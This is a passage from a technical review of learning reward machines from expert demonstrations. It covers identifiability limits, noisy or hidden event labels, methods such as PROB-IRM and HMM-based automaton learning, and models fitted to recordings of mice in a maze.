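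The expert might still reveal a new distinction after a longer history than any the learner has seen. Shehab and colleagues prove that there is a limit to this. If the world has $|S|$ states and the true machine has at most $u$ nodes, histories of length

$$|S|\,u^2$$

are enough to recover a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

The proof works by cutting loops out of long histories. Suppose a learned machine respects every negative example up to that length but violates a longer one. Then two long histories end in the same state and the same learned node, although the expert acts differently after them.

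1. Run the true machine and the learned machine side by side. At each step, the situation is a triple of world state, true node and learned node, and there are at most $|S|\,u^2$ such triples.
2. A history longer than this must visit some triple twice. Cut out everything between the two visits. The rest is still a possible walk, because it continues from the same world state, and it ends in the same triple.
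3. Repeat until both histories are short enough. Each still ends in its original true node, so the expert still acts differently after them. Each also still ends in the original learned node, which is the same for both.

The shortened histories are therefore a negative example within the limit, and the learned machine violates it. This contradicts the assumption that the machine violates no such example.

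### Counting what is left

The number of solutions measures the ambiguity that remains when the learner knows the expert's policy exactly up to a given depth. Some of these solutions are the same machine with its nodes numbered differently. The initial node is fixed, but the other nodes of an $n$-node machine can be numbered in $(n-1)!$ equivalent ways.

| Task | World states | Nodes allowed | Depth used | Depth in the theorem | Solutions |
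|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patrol | 16 | 4 | 6 | 256 | 6, all one machine |
| patrol with hallways | 9 | 4 | 9 | 144 | one machine, renamed |
| stacking | 60 | 3 | 9 | 540 | 2, both one machine |
| stacking with a forbidden configuration | 60 | 4 | 8 | 960 | more than 1,000 |
| the same task | 60 | 3 | 8 | 540 | one machine, renamed |

The patrol task has $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible transition tables. Only six fit the expert's behaviour over histories of six labels, and these are the 3! numberings of the true machine. The expert's behaviour therefore determines the transitions up to the numbering of the states. In Shehab and colleagues' 2026 follow-up, which also hides the labels, the 36 solutions at depth 9 are also all renamings of the true machine.

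The theorem requires 256 labels because it covers the worst case, but a learner can often stop much earlier. Longer histories can only remove solutions, and they never remove the true machine as long as the solver allows enough nodes. So if all the remaining solutions are renamings of one machine, that machine must be the true one.

The required depth also depends on the map. The shortest history that reaches $u_3$ is A, B, C without hallways between the rooms, and A, hallway, B, hallway, C with them.

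### A success that looks like a failure

The stacking tasks have three coloured blocks and three piles. With each action, the robot moves the top block from one pile to another. In the basic task, it has to build configurations a, b and c in that order. All other configurations are labelled "intermediate".

In the harder task, the robot has to build a and then b without passing through a forbidden configuration d. The true machine has four nodes. Once the robot has built a and then b, the machine enters a success node and gives a reward of 1 on every step from then on. If the robot reaches d first, the machine gives a single reward of 0.2, enters a failure node and gives no reward after that.

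The robot's actions no longer affect its reward in either of these final nodes, so the expert moves at random. It behaves the same way after "a, intermediate, b" as after "a, intermediate, d, b", although one history is a success and the other a failure. No negative example can separate the two nodes, and a three-node machine that merges them fits perfectly.

The merged machine can still explain why the expert avoids d, because its rewards can encode the difference. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 now and on every later step is worth 10. A machine that gives a reward of 10 once for b, 0.2 once for d and nothing afterwards therefore creates the same incentives for the expert.

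If the solver has a fourth node, it can use it in many ways that make no difference. Suppose it keeps two final nodes. For each of the four labels, both nodes can stay where they are, both can lead to the first, or both can lead to the second. These three options per label give $3^4 = 81$ ways to connect the two nodes alone. The solver can also choose which of them follows b and which follows d, number the nodes differently, or put the spare node somewhere else.

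Most of the count here comes from distinctions that have no effect on behaviour, so a large count does not always mean that the learner is badly uncertain about the task. But a supervisor using the machine to check whether the robot had succeeded would find a single node for "finished".

### Estimating behaviour from recordings

In practice, a learner has to estimate the prefix tree policy by counting. For each state and label history, it divides the number of times the expert took each action by the number of visits. Two estimates almost always differ a little, so the learner has to test whether the expert really acts differently.

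Shehab and colleagues use confidence bounds, with a 5% error probability in the stacking tests. A standard bound says that after $n$ visits, with probability at least $1-\eta$, the estimated action probabilities differ from the true ones by a total of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2^{|A|}-2}{\eta}}.$$

The total is the sum of the absolute differences over all actions and is at most 2. With nine actions and $\eta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.43 after 100 visits. If the learner has seen 100 visits to the same state after each of two histories, it can be confident that the expert acts differently after them only if the estimates are more than 0.86 apart. If the estimates are 0.1 apart, it needs about 7,400 visits after each history.

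Such small differences are probably common here. At α = 1, an action worth 0.14 less than the best one is only 13% less likely.

The next table shows how many machines remain in the two stacking tasks when each recording is 20 steps long. Machines that differ only by renaming count as one.

| Demonstrations | Stacking: negative examples | Stacking: machines left | Forbidden configuration: negative examples | Forbidden configuration: machines left |
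|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | – | – | 24 | 20 |
| 200 | – | – | 37 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 84 | 12 | 130 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 226 | 6 | – | – |
| 5,000 | 304 | 2 | – | – |
| 100,000 | 1,965 | 2 | 1,680 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,242 | 1 | 4,771 | 2 |

In the basic task, one alternative to the true machine remains after 5,000 demonstrations and even after 100,000. The two machines differ when the robot has built a and b and then returns to a. The robot still needs only c under the true machine, but has to build b again under the alternative. The expert seldom goes back to a, so evidence to distinguish the machines accumulates slowly.

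In the task with the forbidden configuration, the incorrect machine that the data did not rule out is more worrying. In that machine, passing through d after a changes nothing, so the robot can still build b. According to Shehab and colleagues, a history that returns to a after passing through d would reveal the error, because the expert would then act at random instead of heading for b. But an expert that moves at random rarely gets back to a within 20 steps, and a million recordings did not contain enough such cases.

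A likelihood could use the same recordings more efficiently, because it adds up evidence from all states, whereas the test needs many visits to one state after one history. Suppose the rival predicts one action with probability 0.2 and the other eight with 0.1 each, while the expert chooses all nine equally often. Each move provides 0.028 nats of evidence against the rival on average, so 500 moves after d provide 14 nats. If those moves are spread over 60 configurations, each configuration gets about eight, far too few for the test. However, the likelihood needs a planning run for every candidate and a good value of α, and the test needs neither.

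### Tolerating false constraints

With thousands of comparisons, some pairs will pass the test by chance and produce incorrect negative examples. Each of these forces apart two histories that lead to the same node, so a single one is enough to exclude the true machine. Shehab and colleagues therefore treat negative examples as soft constraints. The solver must still produce a valid transition table, but it minimises the number of negative examples the table violates.

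This has a rough Bayesian interpretation. If each constraint were false independently with probability 1.7%, a machine's log-likelihood would fall by $\ln(0.983/0.017) \approx 4.1$ nats for each one it violates, and the table with the fewest violations would be the maximum-likelihood estimate. But the constraints are not independent, because one badly estimated history can appear in hundreds of pairs. Odds computed this way would therefore be much too extreme.

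The soft version was tested on a simulated two-joint robot arm that has to visit three poses. The arm moves continuously, so its angles and speeds were divided into about 17.4 million states, and 25 combinations of torques were allowed. For a machine with three nodes, the theorem would require histories of about 157 million steps, whereas the episodes used to train the expert lasted 160 steps.

The expert was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, so it was not an exact soft planner. The learner derived constraints from one million trajectories, and between 1.4% and 1.9% of those constraints were false. The solver ended with four solutions, or two machines up to renaming. This is a good result for such a large world, but even a million trajectories did not single out one machine, and someone who teaches a robot by hand might record only a few dozen.

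### What the prior decides

More data would eventually rule out the alternative machine that remained possible after 100,000 stacking demonstrations, because it leads to different behaviour from the true machine. With suitable rewards, the merged machine is policy-equivalent to the true one, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds however many demonstrations the learner has.

The prior also affects how much probability an equivalence class receives. Under a uniform prior over four-node tables, a class with more than 1,000 members starts with over 160 times the probability of a class containing only the six numberings of one machine. A uniform prior over tables therefore favours behaviour that needs little memory, even without an explicit penalty for size.

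Murjani and Patel proved that, in their related class of models, the odds can stay fixed even if the recordings visit every node. In their example, an agent sees a signal and can then wait or run to the end of a corridor. The end of the corridor shows the original signal again in the first model and a random signal in the second. An agent that always waits will reach both memory states of the first model, one after each signal, but it never sees anything that distinguishes the models, as it would if it ran to the end even once.

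They also give a fast algorithm for checking such pairs. It follows both models at once through every situation the agent's policy can reach, stopping if their predictions differ. It agreed with a brute-force comparison on all 3,700 pairs they tried.

A similar search would show whether two reward machines are policy-equivalent. The learner solves the planning problem for each machine, then explores the reachable triples of world state, node in one machine and node in the other. The machines are policy-equivalent if the two experts have the same action probabilities in every reachable triple. Two patrol machines have at most 256 triples to check. The search could also provide a better stopping rule. In their follow-up, Shehab and colleagues note that waiting until all solutions are renamings of each other may be too strict, since the learner could stop once they are all policy-equivalent.

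### How much a policy reveals about ordinary rewards

The payments are ambiguous too, for a reason that also applies to ordinary IRL. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, characterise every reward that fits the policy of a soft planner. The learner can choose any number $v(s)$ for each state, and the reward

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

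then produces exactly the policy $\pi$, with $v$ as its value function.

For example, raising $v$ by 1 at the coffee maker raises the reward for every action taken there by 1 and lowers the reward for an action that leads there by 0.9. These changes cancel, so the expert's behaviour stays the same. The policy shows how much better one action is than another, but not how much of that advantage comes immediately.

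Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ free parameters in the rewards.

Observing the expert under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, can resolve this. Cao and colleagues prove that two such policies usually determine the reward up to an added constant. They contrast this with Amin and Singh's setting, where the expert is perfectly optimal and even several well-chosen environments leave the scale of the reward unknown. An expert who makes mistakes reveals the scale, because the frequency of a mistake depends on how much reward it loses. This works only if the learner knows α. Cao and colleagues also warn that two very similar environments may identify the reward in theory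 but greatly magnify errors in the estimated policies.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the requirement into a test that a learner can run before collecting data. The learner stacks the transition matrices of the two environments into one matrix and computes its rank. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is $2|S| - 1$.

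Rolland and colleagues also found that the reward cannot be identified from any number of experts if part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does. For instance, an expert who earned a bonus whenever it rained would act the same as one who did not. Full identification is not always necessary, though. They also give conditions under which any reward that fits two experts leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment.

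### Does a second environment help with reward machines?

Restricting the possible rewards makes them easier to identify, as Rolland and colleagues show for rewards built from a fixed set of features. A reward machine is such a restriction. The patrol task has 64 pairs of cell and node with four actions each, so an arbitrary reward on the product MDP would have 256 values, 64 of them free, while the machine has only 16 reward values.

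Some freedom remains even so. Give each node $u$ any number $\phi(u)$ and change the payments to

$$\delta_r'(u, \ell) = \delta_r(u, \ell) + \gamma\,\phi\big(\delta_u(u, \ell)\big) - \phi(u),$$

where $\ell$ is the label. The agent receives $\gamma\phi$ when it enters a node and returns $\phi$ on the next step, and the two cancel after discounting. This is a case of reward shaping, which, as Cao and colleagues recount, Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 to preserve the optimal policies in every environment. At least four of the 16 patrol payments are therefore free, counting the added constant.

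The merged stacking machine is an example. Setting $\phi = 10$ for the success node and 0 for the others changes the reward for b to $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ and the rewards in the success node to $1 + 9 - 10 = 0$. The success and failure nodes then give the same rewards, so they can merge.

A new map cannot separate the two machines, because the extra rewards cancel on any map as long as the task continues indefinitely and the discount factor stays the same. Cao and colleagues' result about two environments does not apply, because it assumes that a given state and action have the same reward in both. A machine's reward depends on the next label, so the expected reward for an action changes with the map. A different discount factor does separate the machines. At 0.5, the true machine's stream of rewards for success is worth 2, while the merged machine still gives 10, so an expert following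 the merged machine would pursue b more single-mindedly.

A second map can reveal transitions that the first never triggers. Suppose the four patrol rooms, A to D, are in a row. An agent that has visited A and still needs B cannot enter C or D, because B is in the way, and one that needs C cannot enter D, so three entries of the transition table are never used. Each could lead to any of the four nodes, so 64 tables give the same behaviour. On a map where every room borders all the others, the expert would sometimes enter the rooms out of order, and its next moves would show what those entries are.

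## When event labels are hidden or noisy

In the patrol task, the learner knew which room each cell belonged to. Shehab and colleagues (2026) remove this knowledge. The learner still knows the world's transition probabilities, the expert's exact action probabilities and an upper limit on the number of nodes. But a history consists only of cells, so the learner has to infer the labelling function together with the machine. A detector that sometimes misreads labels creates a milder version of the same problem.

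### Inferring the labels along with the machine

With known labels, the patrol task has $4^{16}$ possible transition tables. Hidden labels multiply this number by the number of ways to label the cells. Label names are arbitrary, so Shehab and colleagues always give the first cell label 1. The other 15 cells can then be labelled in $4^{15}$ (about a billion) ways, which gives $4^{31}$ (about $5 \times 10^{18}$) combinations of labelling and table.

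Each combination is equivalent to a machine that reads cells directly. The table for such a machine has 64 entries (four nodes times 16 cells), so there are $4^{64}$ possible tables, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Assuming that cells come in only four kinds rules out nearly all of them, even though the learner doesn't know each cell's kind.

The learner can infer a cell's hidden label from the expert's behaviour only through the label's effect on the reward machine. It can find out that certain cells share a label, but not that people call them room A. If two rooms caused the same transitions and gave the same reward at every node, the learner could not tell them apart.

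The lemma from the labelled case still holds, with histories of cells in place of histories of labels. For a history $\tau$ of cells that leads to the current cell $s$, the expert's behaviour is

$$\pi_{\text{hist}}(a \mid s, \tau) = \pi\big(a \mid s, \delta_u^*(u_0, L(\tau))\big),$$

where $L(\tau)$ is the unknown sequence of labels along the way. If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two histories, the two label sequences must lead to different nodes, whatever the labels are.

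Each such pair of histories is a weaker constraint than before, though, because a table that violates it under one labelling may satisfy it under another. For example, the coffee expert goes left from (4,6) at the start but down from there after visiting (3,6). A learner with labels can attribute the change to "coffee". Without labels, a machine that reads the same label everywhere and counts steps also separates the two histories. Shehab and colleagues can exclude such counters with an optional rule that repeating a label never changes the machine's state again.

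Histories of length $|S|\,u^2$ are still enough when the true machine and the learned machine each have their own labelling function. The cell determines the label under either function, so the number of triples of cell, true node and learned node counted in the proof does not increase. For the patrol task, the limit stays at 256 steps.

### What the missing labels cost

Besides the patrol task, Shehab and colleagues tested a warehouse task on a 4-by-4 grid. The robot has to go back and forth between a pick-up cell and a drop-off cell while avoiding four dangerous cells.

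| Task | Length of histories | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| warehouse | 3 | more than 150,000 |
| warehouse | 9 | 12, all renamings of the true one |
| patrol | 6 | 1,152 |
| patrol | 9 | 36, all renamings of the true one |

The 36 patrol solutions come from six ways to number the nodes and six ways to name the labels. The result was the same when the rooms had irregular shapes.

Six-step histories were enough to identify the patrol task's reward machine when labels were known, but they leave 1,152 solutions when labels are hidden. If each distinct candidate appears in all 36 renamings, there are 32 distinct candidates. Under a uniform prior, the learner then needs another 5 bits (3.5 nats) of information to identify the machine, which three more steps of history provide.

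This is a small loss of information from hiding all the labels, but the comparison covers one task on one map. The method assigns no probabilities, so the figure of 5 bits depends on a flat prior that Shehab and colleagues did not propose. A prior that favours connected rooms, for instance, might make some of the 32 candidates more probable than others. Sampling may also have inflated the count of 32. At nine steps there were 414 million negative examples, and the solver received a random sample of 5,000 for each final cell. If Shehab and colleagues also sampled at six steps, using every negative example might have left fewer candidates.

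The comparison also leaves out the data needed to estimate the expert's behaviour, which is probably a much larger requirement. A learner with labels can pool all recordings that share a label history. Without labels, it has to estimate the action probabilities separately after each history of cells. With four actions and the confidence bound from the stacking tests, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 4,500 visits after each history. The patrol task has 6,895 histories of up to six steps, which would need 31 million visits even if the expert spread them evenly. At nine steps there are 382,000 histories, and the required visits rise to 1.7 billion.

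Shehab and colleagues reduce the number of histories by querying the expert about pairs on which the remaining candidates split roughly in half. This settled the patrol task by 13 steps in 96.6% of trials.

### A belief in place of a node

A detector gives the learner some information about the labels, but often less than its accuracy suggests. Parac and colleagues work through an example in OfficeWorld, where 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee maker. Their sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When it fires, the probability of coffee is

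$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65.$$

A third of its detections are false, because there are so many cells without coffee where it can go wrong.

After such a detection, the learner cannot say which node the machine is in. It can keep a belief $b_t(u)$, the probability of each node $u$ at step $t$. If $x_t$ is the detector's output and $P(\ell \mid x_t)$ the resulting probability of label $\ell$, the update is

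$$b_t(u') = \sum_{u} b_{t-1}(u) \sum_{\ell\,:\,\delta_u(u,\ell) = u'} P(\ell \mid x_t).$$

In the example, the belief starts almost entirely on $u_0$. After the detection, it is 0.65 on $u_1$ (carrying coffee) and 0.35 on $u_0$.

To infer a machine from demonstrations, the learner also has to consider what the expert did. Suppose the expert perceives the labels correctly and therefore knows the node. The likelihood then adds up all the label sequences that might have occurred, each weighted by its probability:

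$$P(D \mid R) \propto \sum_{\ell_0, \dots, \ell_k} \prod_{t=0}^{k} P(\ell_t \mid x_t)\; \pi_R\big(a_t \mid s_t, \delta_u^*(u_0, \ell_0 \dots \ell_t)\big).$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the policy of an expert who follows machine $R$. With a perfect detector, only one sequence has nonzero probability, and the formula reduces to the likelihood that Topper and colleagues use.

Twenty steps with four labels have about a trillion label sequences, but the learner doesn't need to list them. It can carry one number per node from step to step:

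$$f_t(u') = \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t, u') \sum_{u} f_{t-1}(u) \sum_{\ell\,:\,\delta_u(u,\ell) = u'} P(\ell \mid x_t).$$

The likelihood is the sum of the final numbers. This is the forward algorithm for hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes over time and the learner sees only noisy observations of it. For a machine with four nodes, the twenty steps now take 320 terms.

The recursion multiplies the belief update by the probability of the expert's move, so the move is also evidence about the node. For example, suppose the sensor has just fired and the expert then moves towards the office, a move with probability 0.6 if the expert has coffee and 0.2 if not. The move raises the odds that the expert has coffee from 1.9 to 5.6, and the belief from 0.65 to 0.85. It also contributes a factor of $0.65 \times 0.6 + 0.35 \times 0.2 = 0.46$ to the likelihood of the coffee machine. A learner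 that treated the detection as certain would have used 0.6.

### Errors that repeat

The sum over sequences treats the labels at different steps as independent, which is wrong if a place keeps its label. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. If the robot digs in a cell that it thinks contains gold with probability 0.3, its belief that it has gold is 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after a second dig in the same cell, and $1 - 0.7^k$ after $k$ digs. The cell either contains gold or doesn't, so the belief should stay at 0.3 however many times the robot digs there.

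The update also cannot correct an earlier guess. Li and colleagues describe a world that stays in one of two possible states for the whole episode. In one of them, an event moves the machine to a second node that it never leaves. An agent that has seen nothing informative assigns that node a belief of 0.5. If the next observation proves that the world is in the other state, the event never happened, but the belief in the second node stays at 0.5 or more because no transition leads back.

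They compared three ways for an agent to track its current node in a known machine. The first, rounding, treats each label as true if its probability is at least one half. The second is the belief update above, and the third is a neural network that predicts the node from the whole history. The table shows what the agents learned to do in three of the four test environments.

| Environment | Rounding | Belief update | Network |
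|---|---|---|---|
| gold mining | digs up pyrite that it takes for gold, then leaves | digs in the same cells over and over | digs in several different cells |
| driving past a traffic light | reverses through red lights | waits for green | waits for green |
| cleaning a kitchen | does the chores | stays outside the kitchen | does the chores |

The driving agent cannot see the light while reversing, and the light is red less than half the time, so rounding the probability of red always gives "not red". In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-third chance of being done at the start, and the agent cannot check from outside. The belief update counts this chance again at every step, so after ten steps the agent is 98% sure that any given chore is done. In the fourth environment, where a robot car must touch a pillar of the right colour, all three methods produced good policies.

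Li and colleagues did not set a fixed noise level. In every task except gold mining, they detected events with neural networks, which remained unsure about important events such as running a red light. Predicting the machine's current node worked about as well as having perfect labels in all four environments. A neural network made the predictions in three of them, and a simple rule that ignores repeated digs did so in the gold task. However, the network was trained on 2,000 random episodes labelled with the true events and nodes, and the agents received the true rewards during training. Someone who has only an expert's recordings has none of this, and doesn't know the machine either. The warning about repeated errors still applies, because a learner with the wrong belief attributes the expert's moves to the wrong node.

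A likelihood for demonstrations can avoid the problem by summing over labelling functions, so that each cell has one label throughout:

$$P(D \mid R) \propto \sum_{L} P(L) \prod_{t} P(x_t \mid L(s_t))\; \pi_{R,L}\big(a_t \mid s_t, \delta_u^*(u_0, L(s_0) \dots L(s_t))\big).$$

If the detector also repeats its errors, the product should include only one output per cell. The policy now has $L$ as a subscript because the expert's plan depends on the label of every cell, including cells the expert never enters. Without a detector, the factor $P(x_t \mid L(s_t))$ disappears, leaving a likelihood for the hidden-label setting of Shehab and colleagues.

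This sum is much harder to compute. The forward algorithm no longer works, because the label at one step fixes the label at every later visit to the same cell. Sixteen cells with four possible labels each have 4.3 billion labellings, and each labelling needs its own planning run.

### Learning a machine through a faulty detector

PROB-IRM, the method in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), infers the reward machine itself from noisy labels while an agent explores OfficeWorld by trial and error. At the end of each episode, the agent learns for certain whether it succeeded, failed or ran out of time.

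PROB-IRM samples label sequences from the probabilities that the detector provides. A logic-based search program then looks for the reward machine that minimizes the sum of its description length and a penalty for each sequence whose outcome it gets wrong. The agent trains on this machine using the belief update. If the agent's beliefs at the end of episodes differ too much from the real outcomes, PROB-IRM learns a new machine.

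The 2026 paper by Parac and colleagues extends the method to neural policies and continuous worlds. Both papers measure noise by the probability that a detection is correct. In their main tests, only the sensors for the task's first events are noisy. The table compares agents trained with PROB-IRM to agents that had a correct, hand-built reward machine.

| Task | 2024: 0.9 | 2024: 0.8 | 2024: 0.5 | 2026: 0.9 | 2026: 0.8 |
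|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, then office | similar | similar | similar | similar | similar |
| coffee and mail, then office | similar | similar | worse | similar | similar |
| A, B, C, D in order | similar | worse | worse | similar | worse |

In the 2026 tests, the weaker result on the last task came from one difficult set of maps. The method also handled every noise level in a continuous world where the agent has to touch coloured balls in order. An older method that treats labels as correct did well on most tasks without noise, but much worse with noise.

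When all the sensors were noisy in the coffee task, the 2024 version did not finish within 24 hours at a level of 0.5. Parać and colleagues put the practical limit at about 0.75.

Long tasks are harder too. In 2026 experiments with detections correct 80% of the time, agents did well when they had to visit up to three locations in order, less well with four and very badly with five. If detections are independent, a sampled sequence of three is entirely correct with probability 0.51 and a sequence of five with probability 0.33, before counting false alarms. A learner watching an expert through the same detector would face the same decline in correct sequences, although the expert's moves could make up for some of it.

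The belief update in PROB-IRM has the flaw Li and colleagues found. If the agent stays at the coffee maker for two more steps, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.96 without any new information. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect from this flaw in their tests.

### Why the results carry over only in part

PROB-IRM's score looks like a negative log posterior, but it doesn't behave like one as data accumulate. In the 2026 version, the penalties always add up to the same total, however many episodes the agent has recorded. Parac and colleagues construct a task in which reaching either A or B counts as success. Each rule in the machine costs 6 and the penalties total 10. If half of the episodes end at A and half at B, a machine with both rules costs 12, while a machine with only one costs $6 + 5 = 11$. The wrong machine wins, and more episodes do not change that.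 Under Bayes' rule, the evidence for the second rule would grow with every episode. (The experiments used a total of 3,200, so only rare events would be at risk.)

The aim also differs from inferring what an expert wants, because a machine that trains a better agent may not describe the true task. In the 2026 test of the coffee task with all sensors noisy, agents with a learned machine did better than agents with the correct one. False detections could make the agent register the task as finished when it was not, and the learned machine made this less likely.

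The biggest obstacle to using PROB-IRM on expert demonstrations is that it needs episode outcomes, including failures. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the agent can reach only by way of the coffee maker. No episode there shows the agent arriving without coffee, so PROB-IRM would learn that the task is only to reach the office. It would make the same mistake with an expert's recordings from any building, even one with a direct route to the office, because the expert always gets coffee first and PROB-IRM does not use that detour as evidence.

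In *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2022) treat the node as the hidden state. Their agent explores at random and observes its position, the labels and the rewards, but not the node. They fit the transition probabilities of the whole product MDP with the Baum–Welch algorithm, which uses the forward recursion to search for a maximum-likelihood estimate. They then extract the automaton by merging nodes so that transitions leaving the same cell and node with the same label lead to the same next node.

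The method worked on grids of up to 5 by 5 cells and automata of up to five nodes. The learner needs only an upper limit on the number of nodes. Abate and colleagues also prove that the automaton may not be unique, even if the learner knows the product MDP exactly. For example, if every route to the stairs crosses a carpet, the learner cannot tell from the rewards whether the task requires crossing it. Their method removes any label it can do without because it prefers simpler automata, not because the data rule the label out.

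This learner observes labels and rewards, but a demonstration with hidden labels provides neither. The expert's moves could replace the rewards as evidence in the same recursion. Even then, Baum–Welch would return one estimate, which might be only a local optimum, without probabilities for the alternatives.

### Is there a full posterior?

None of these methods computes a full posterior over the machine and the labels from demonstrations alone. Shehab and colleagues infer both without rewards or outcomes, and describe their method as the first to do so from state histories. But they require the expert's exact policy and return a list of candidates without probabilities. Topper and colleagues define a posterior over machines from demonstrations, but their learner needs the labels and returns one machine. According to Parac and colleagues, Verginis and colleagues update beliefs about the labels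 by Bayes' rule while an agent learns, but round those beliefs to definite labels before looking for a machine.

The likelihood that sums over labelling functions would provide the missing posterior if a sampler could explore machines and labellings together. The sampler could propose changing one table entry or the label of one cell, and each proposal would require a planning run. Relabelling a cell can change the best route from everywhere, so a single proposal may alter the probability of thousands of recorded moves. The posterior would also have many equally high peaks, at least 36 in the patrol task, because renaming nodes or labels doesn't change the predicted behaviour. A sampler that finds only one of these peaks can still predict behaviour correctly, but missing a peak where the rooms themselves are different would be a serious failure.

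## Mice in a maze: inference from real animals

In most of the earlier examples, researchers chose the reward and could check the inferred reward against it. Nobody knows an animal's true reward, so researchers can only judge a model by how well it describes the animal's behaviour. Several groups have fitted different models of history-dependent goals to the same recordings of mice.

The recordings come from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* by Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who gave each of 20 mice, one at a time, seven hours of access to a dark maze. The maze branches like a tree and has 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 places in all. A tunnel connects it to the mouse's cage. Ten of the mice were short of water, and for them a port at one dead end gave a drop of water and then shut off for 90 seconds. The other ten had water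 in the cage and got none in the maze.

The thirsty mice learned the six-step route to the port after about ten drinks. They still spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring rather than walking directly to the port or the exit. They began only about half of their visits with a trip to the port, and they went on exploring after about 90% of drinks.

Three of the analyses below use a much smaller selection, which Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) made in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*. It contains 200 recordings from the thirsty mice, each 22 one-second steps long. This is at most a fifth of their visits, since each mouse made over a hundred. A clustering algorithm picked visits that resembled each other, which also removed roughly the first 25 visits of each mouse. If a model of these recordings finds that mice go for water first and then head home,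 that is partly due to the selection. No recording can contain two drinks, because the port pauses for 90 seconds after each one.

### A machine with three labels and two nodes

Shehab and colleagues labelled the port "water", the central junction "home" and the other 125 places "other". They allowed at most two nodes and applied their confidence test with an error probability of 0.1%, which left exactly one machine. In the machine's first node, the mouse seeks water. When the mouse reaches the port, the machine moves to its second node, where the mouse explores or goes home.

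The labels and the two-node limit had already excluded almost everything else. Two nodes and three labels allow $2^6 = 64$ transition tables, and the rule that repeating a label never moves the machine again leaves 27. Now suppose the mice act differently at some "other" place depending on what happened before. If "other" always led to the same node, the machine would forget the past at every such place, so "other" has to leave the node unchanged. Only five tables with any memory satisfy this:

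| "water" leads to | "home" leads to | What the machine remembers |
|---|---|---|
| second node | no change | whether the mouse has reached the port |
| second node | first node | whether it has reached the port since it was last home |
| first node | second node | whether it has been home since it last reached the port |
| second node | second node | whether it has reached either |
| no change | second node | whether it has been home |

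The recordings start at home, so the last two machines enter the second node immediately and never leave it. The other three change nodes at the port. The data could therefore show whether behaviour changes and whether going home reverses the change, but these labels allowed a first change of goal only at the port.

We would also expect some change in behavior at the port from a mouse without goals. The port is in a dead end, so the mouse must return to the junction it just passed. Rosenberg and colleagues found that mice at a junction strongly prefer moving forward to turning back. A mouse with only this habit would often enter the port's corridor on the way in, but rarely turn back into it on the way out. The model's state includes the mouse's location but not the direction it came from, so the method can infer a change of goal from this habit alone. A good check would be to run the same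 analysis on simulated mice that have the measured turning habits and no goals. If it returned the same machine, the machine would be weak evidence about what real mice want.

The amount of data is another limit. Even if the mice always took one action before drinking and a different one afterwards, the confidence test would need 21 visits to the same place after each history. The 200 recordings contain 4,400 steps spread over 127 places, so probably only the busy route between home and the port has enough visits.

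Shehab and colleagues then fitted the rewards. The method uses the logarithms of the estimated action probabilities, but about 92% of these probabilities were zero, so they raised every probability below 0.05 to 0.05. The distance between the machine's policy and the mice's policy was 2.66, only about a tenth less than the 2.97 for a random policy.

With three nodes, one of the learned machines had a distance of 2.71, slightly worse than with two. A three-node machine can reproduce any two-node machine, so a search for the best fit would never do worse with three nodes than with two. The fit can get worse here because the solver chooses transitions that satisfy its constraints before the method fits any rewards.

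### Goals that drift or switch

The other models have no event labels and let the reward change over time. This makes inference harder because, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, ambiguity about a changing reward can arise at every step. Each model therefore needs an assumption about how goals change.

Ashwood and colleagues assume that they drift. In their dynamic IRL, the reward at place $s$ and time $t$ is

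$$r_t(s) = \sum_k w_{k,t}\, u_k(s),$$

where each goal map $u_k$ gives a reward to every place and the weight $w_{k,t}$ states how much that map counts at time $t$. The weights follow a random walk, so large jumps are improbable. The method alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights until it reaches a MAP estimate. Two maps were enough, one for water and one for home, and the home reward overtook the water reward after about six seconds.

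All the recordings share the same weights, so the goal this model predicts depends only on elapsed time. It predicts the same change of goal after six seconds whether the mouse has reached the port or is still on its way. This works acceptably well on recordings chosen for their similar timing. With two maps the model has $(127 + 22) \times 2 = 298$ parameters, whereas the two-node machine has six transitions and six rewards.

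Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume that a mouse switches suddenly between several intentions, each with its own reward. At every step, it may switch to another intention with a fixed probability. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the probability of each intention at each moment, using the Baum–Welch algorithm, and finding the rewards for each intention, using a closed-form method. On the same 200 recordings, they used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters, to choose two intentions, "thirsty" and "tired". The mice were more likely to switch from thirsty to tired than back.

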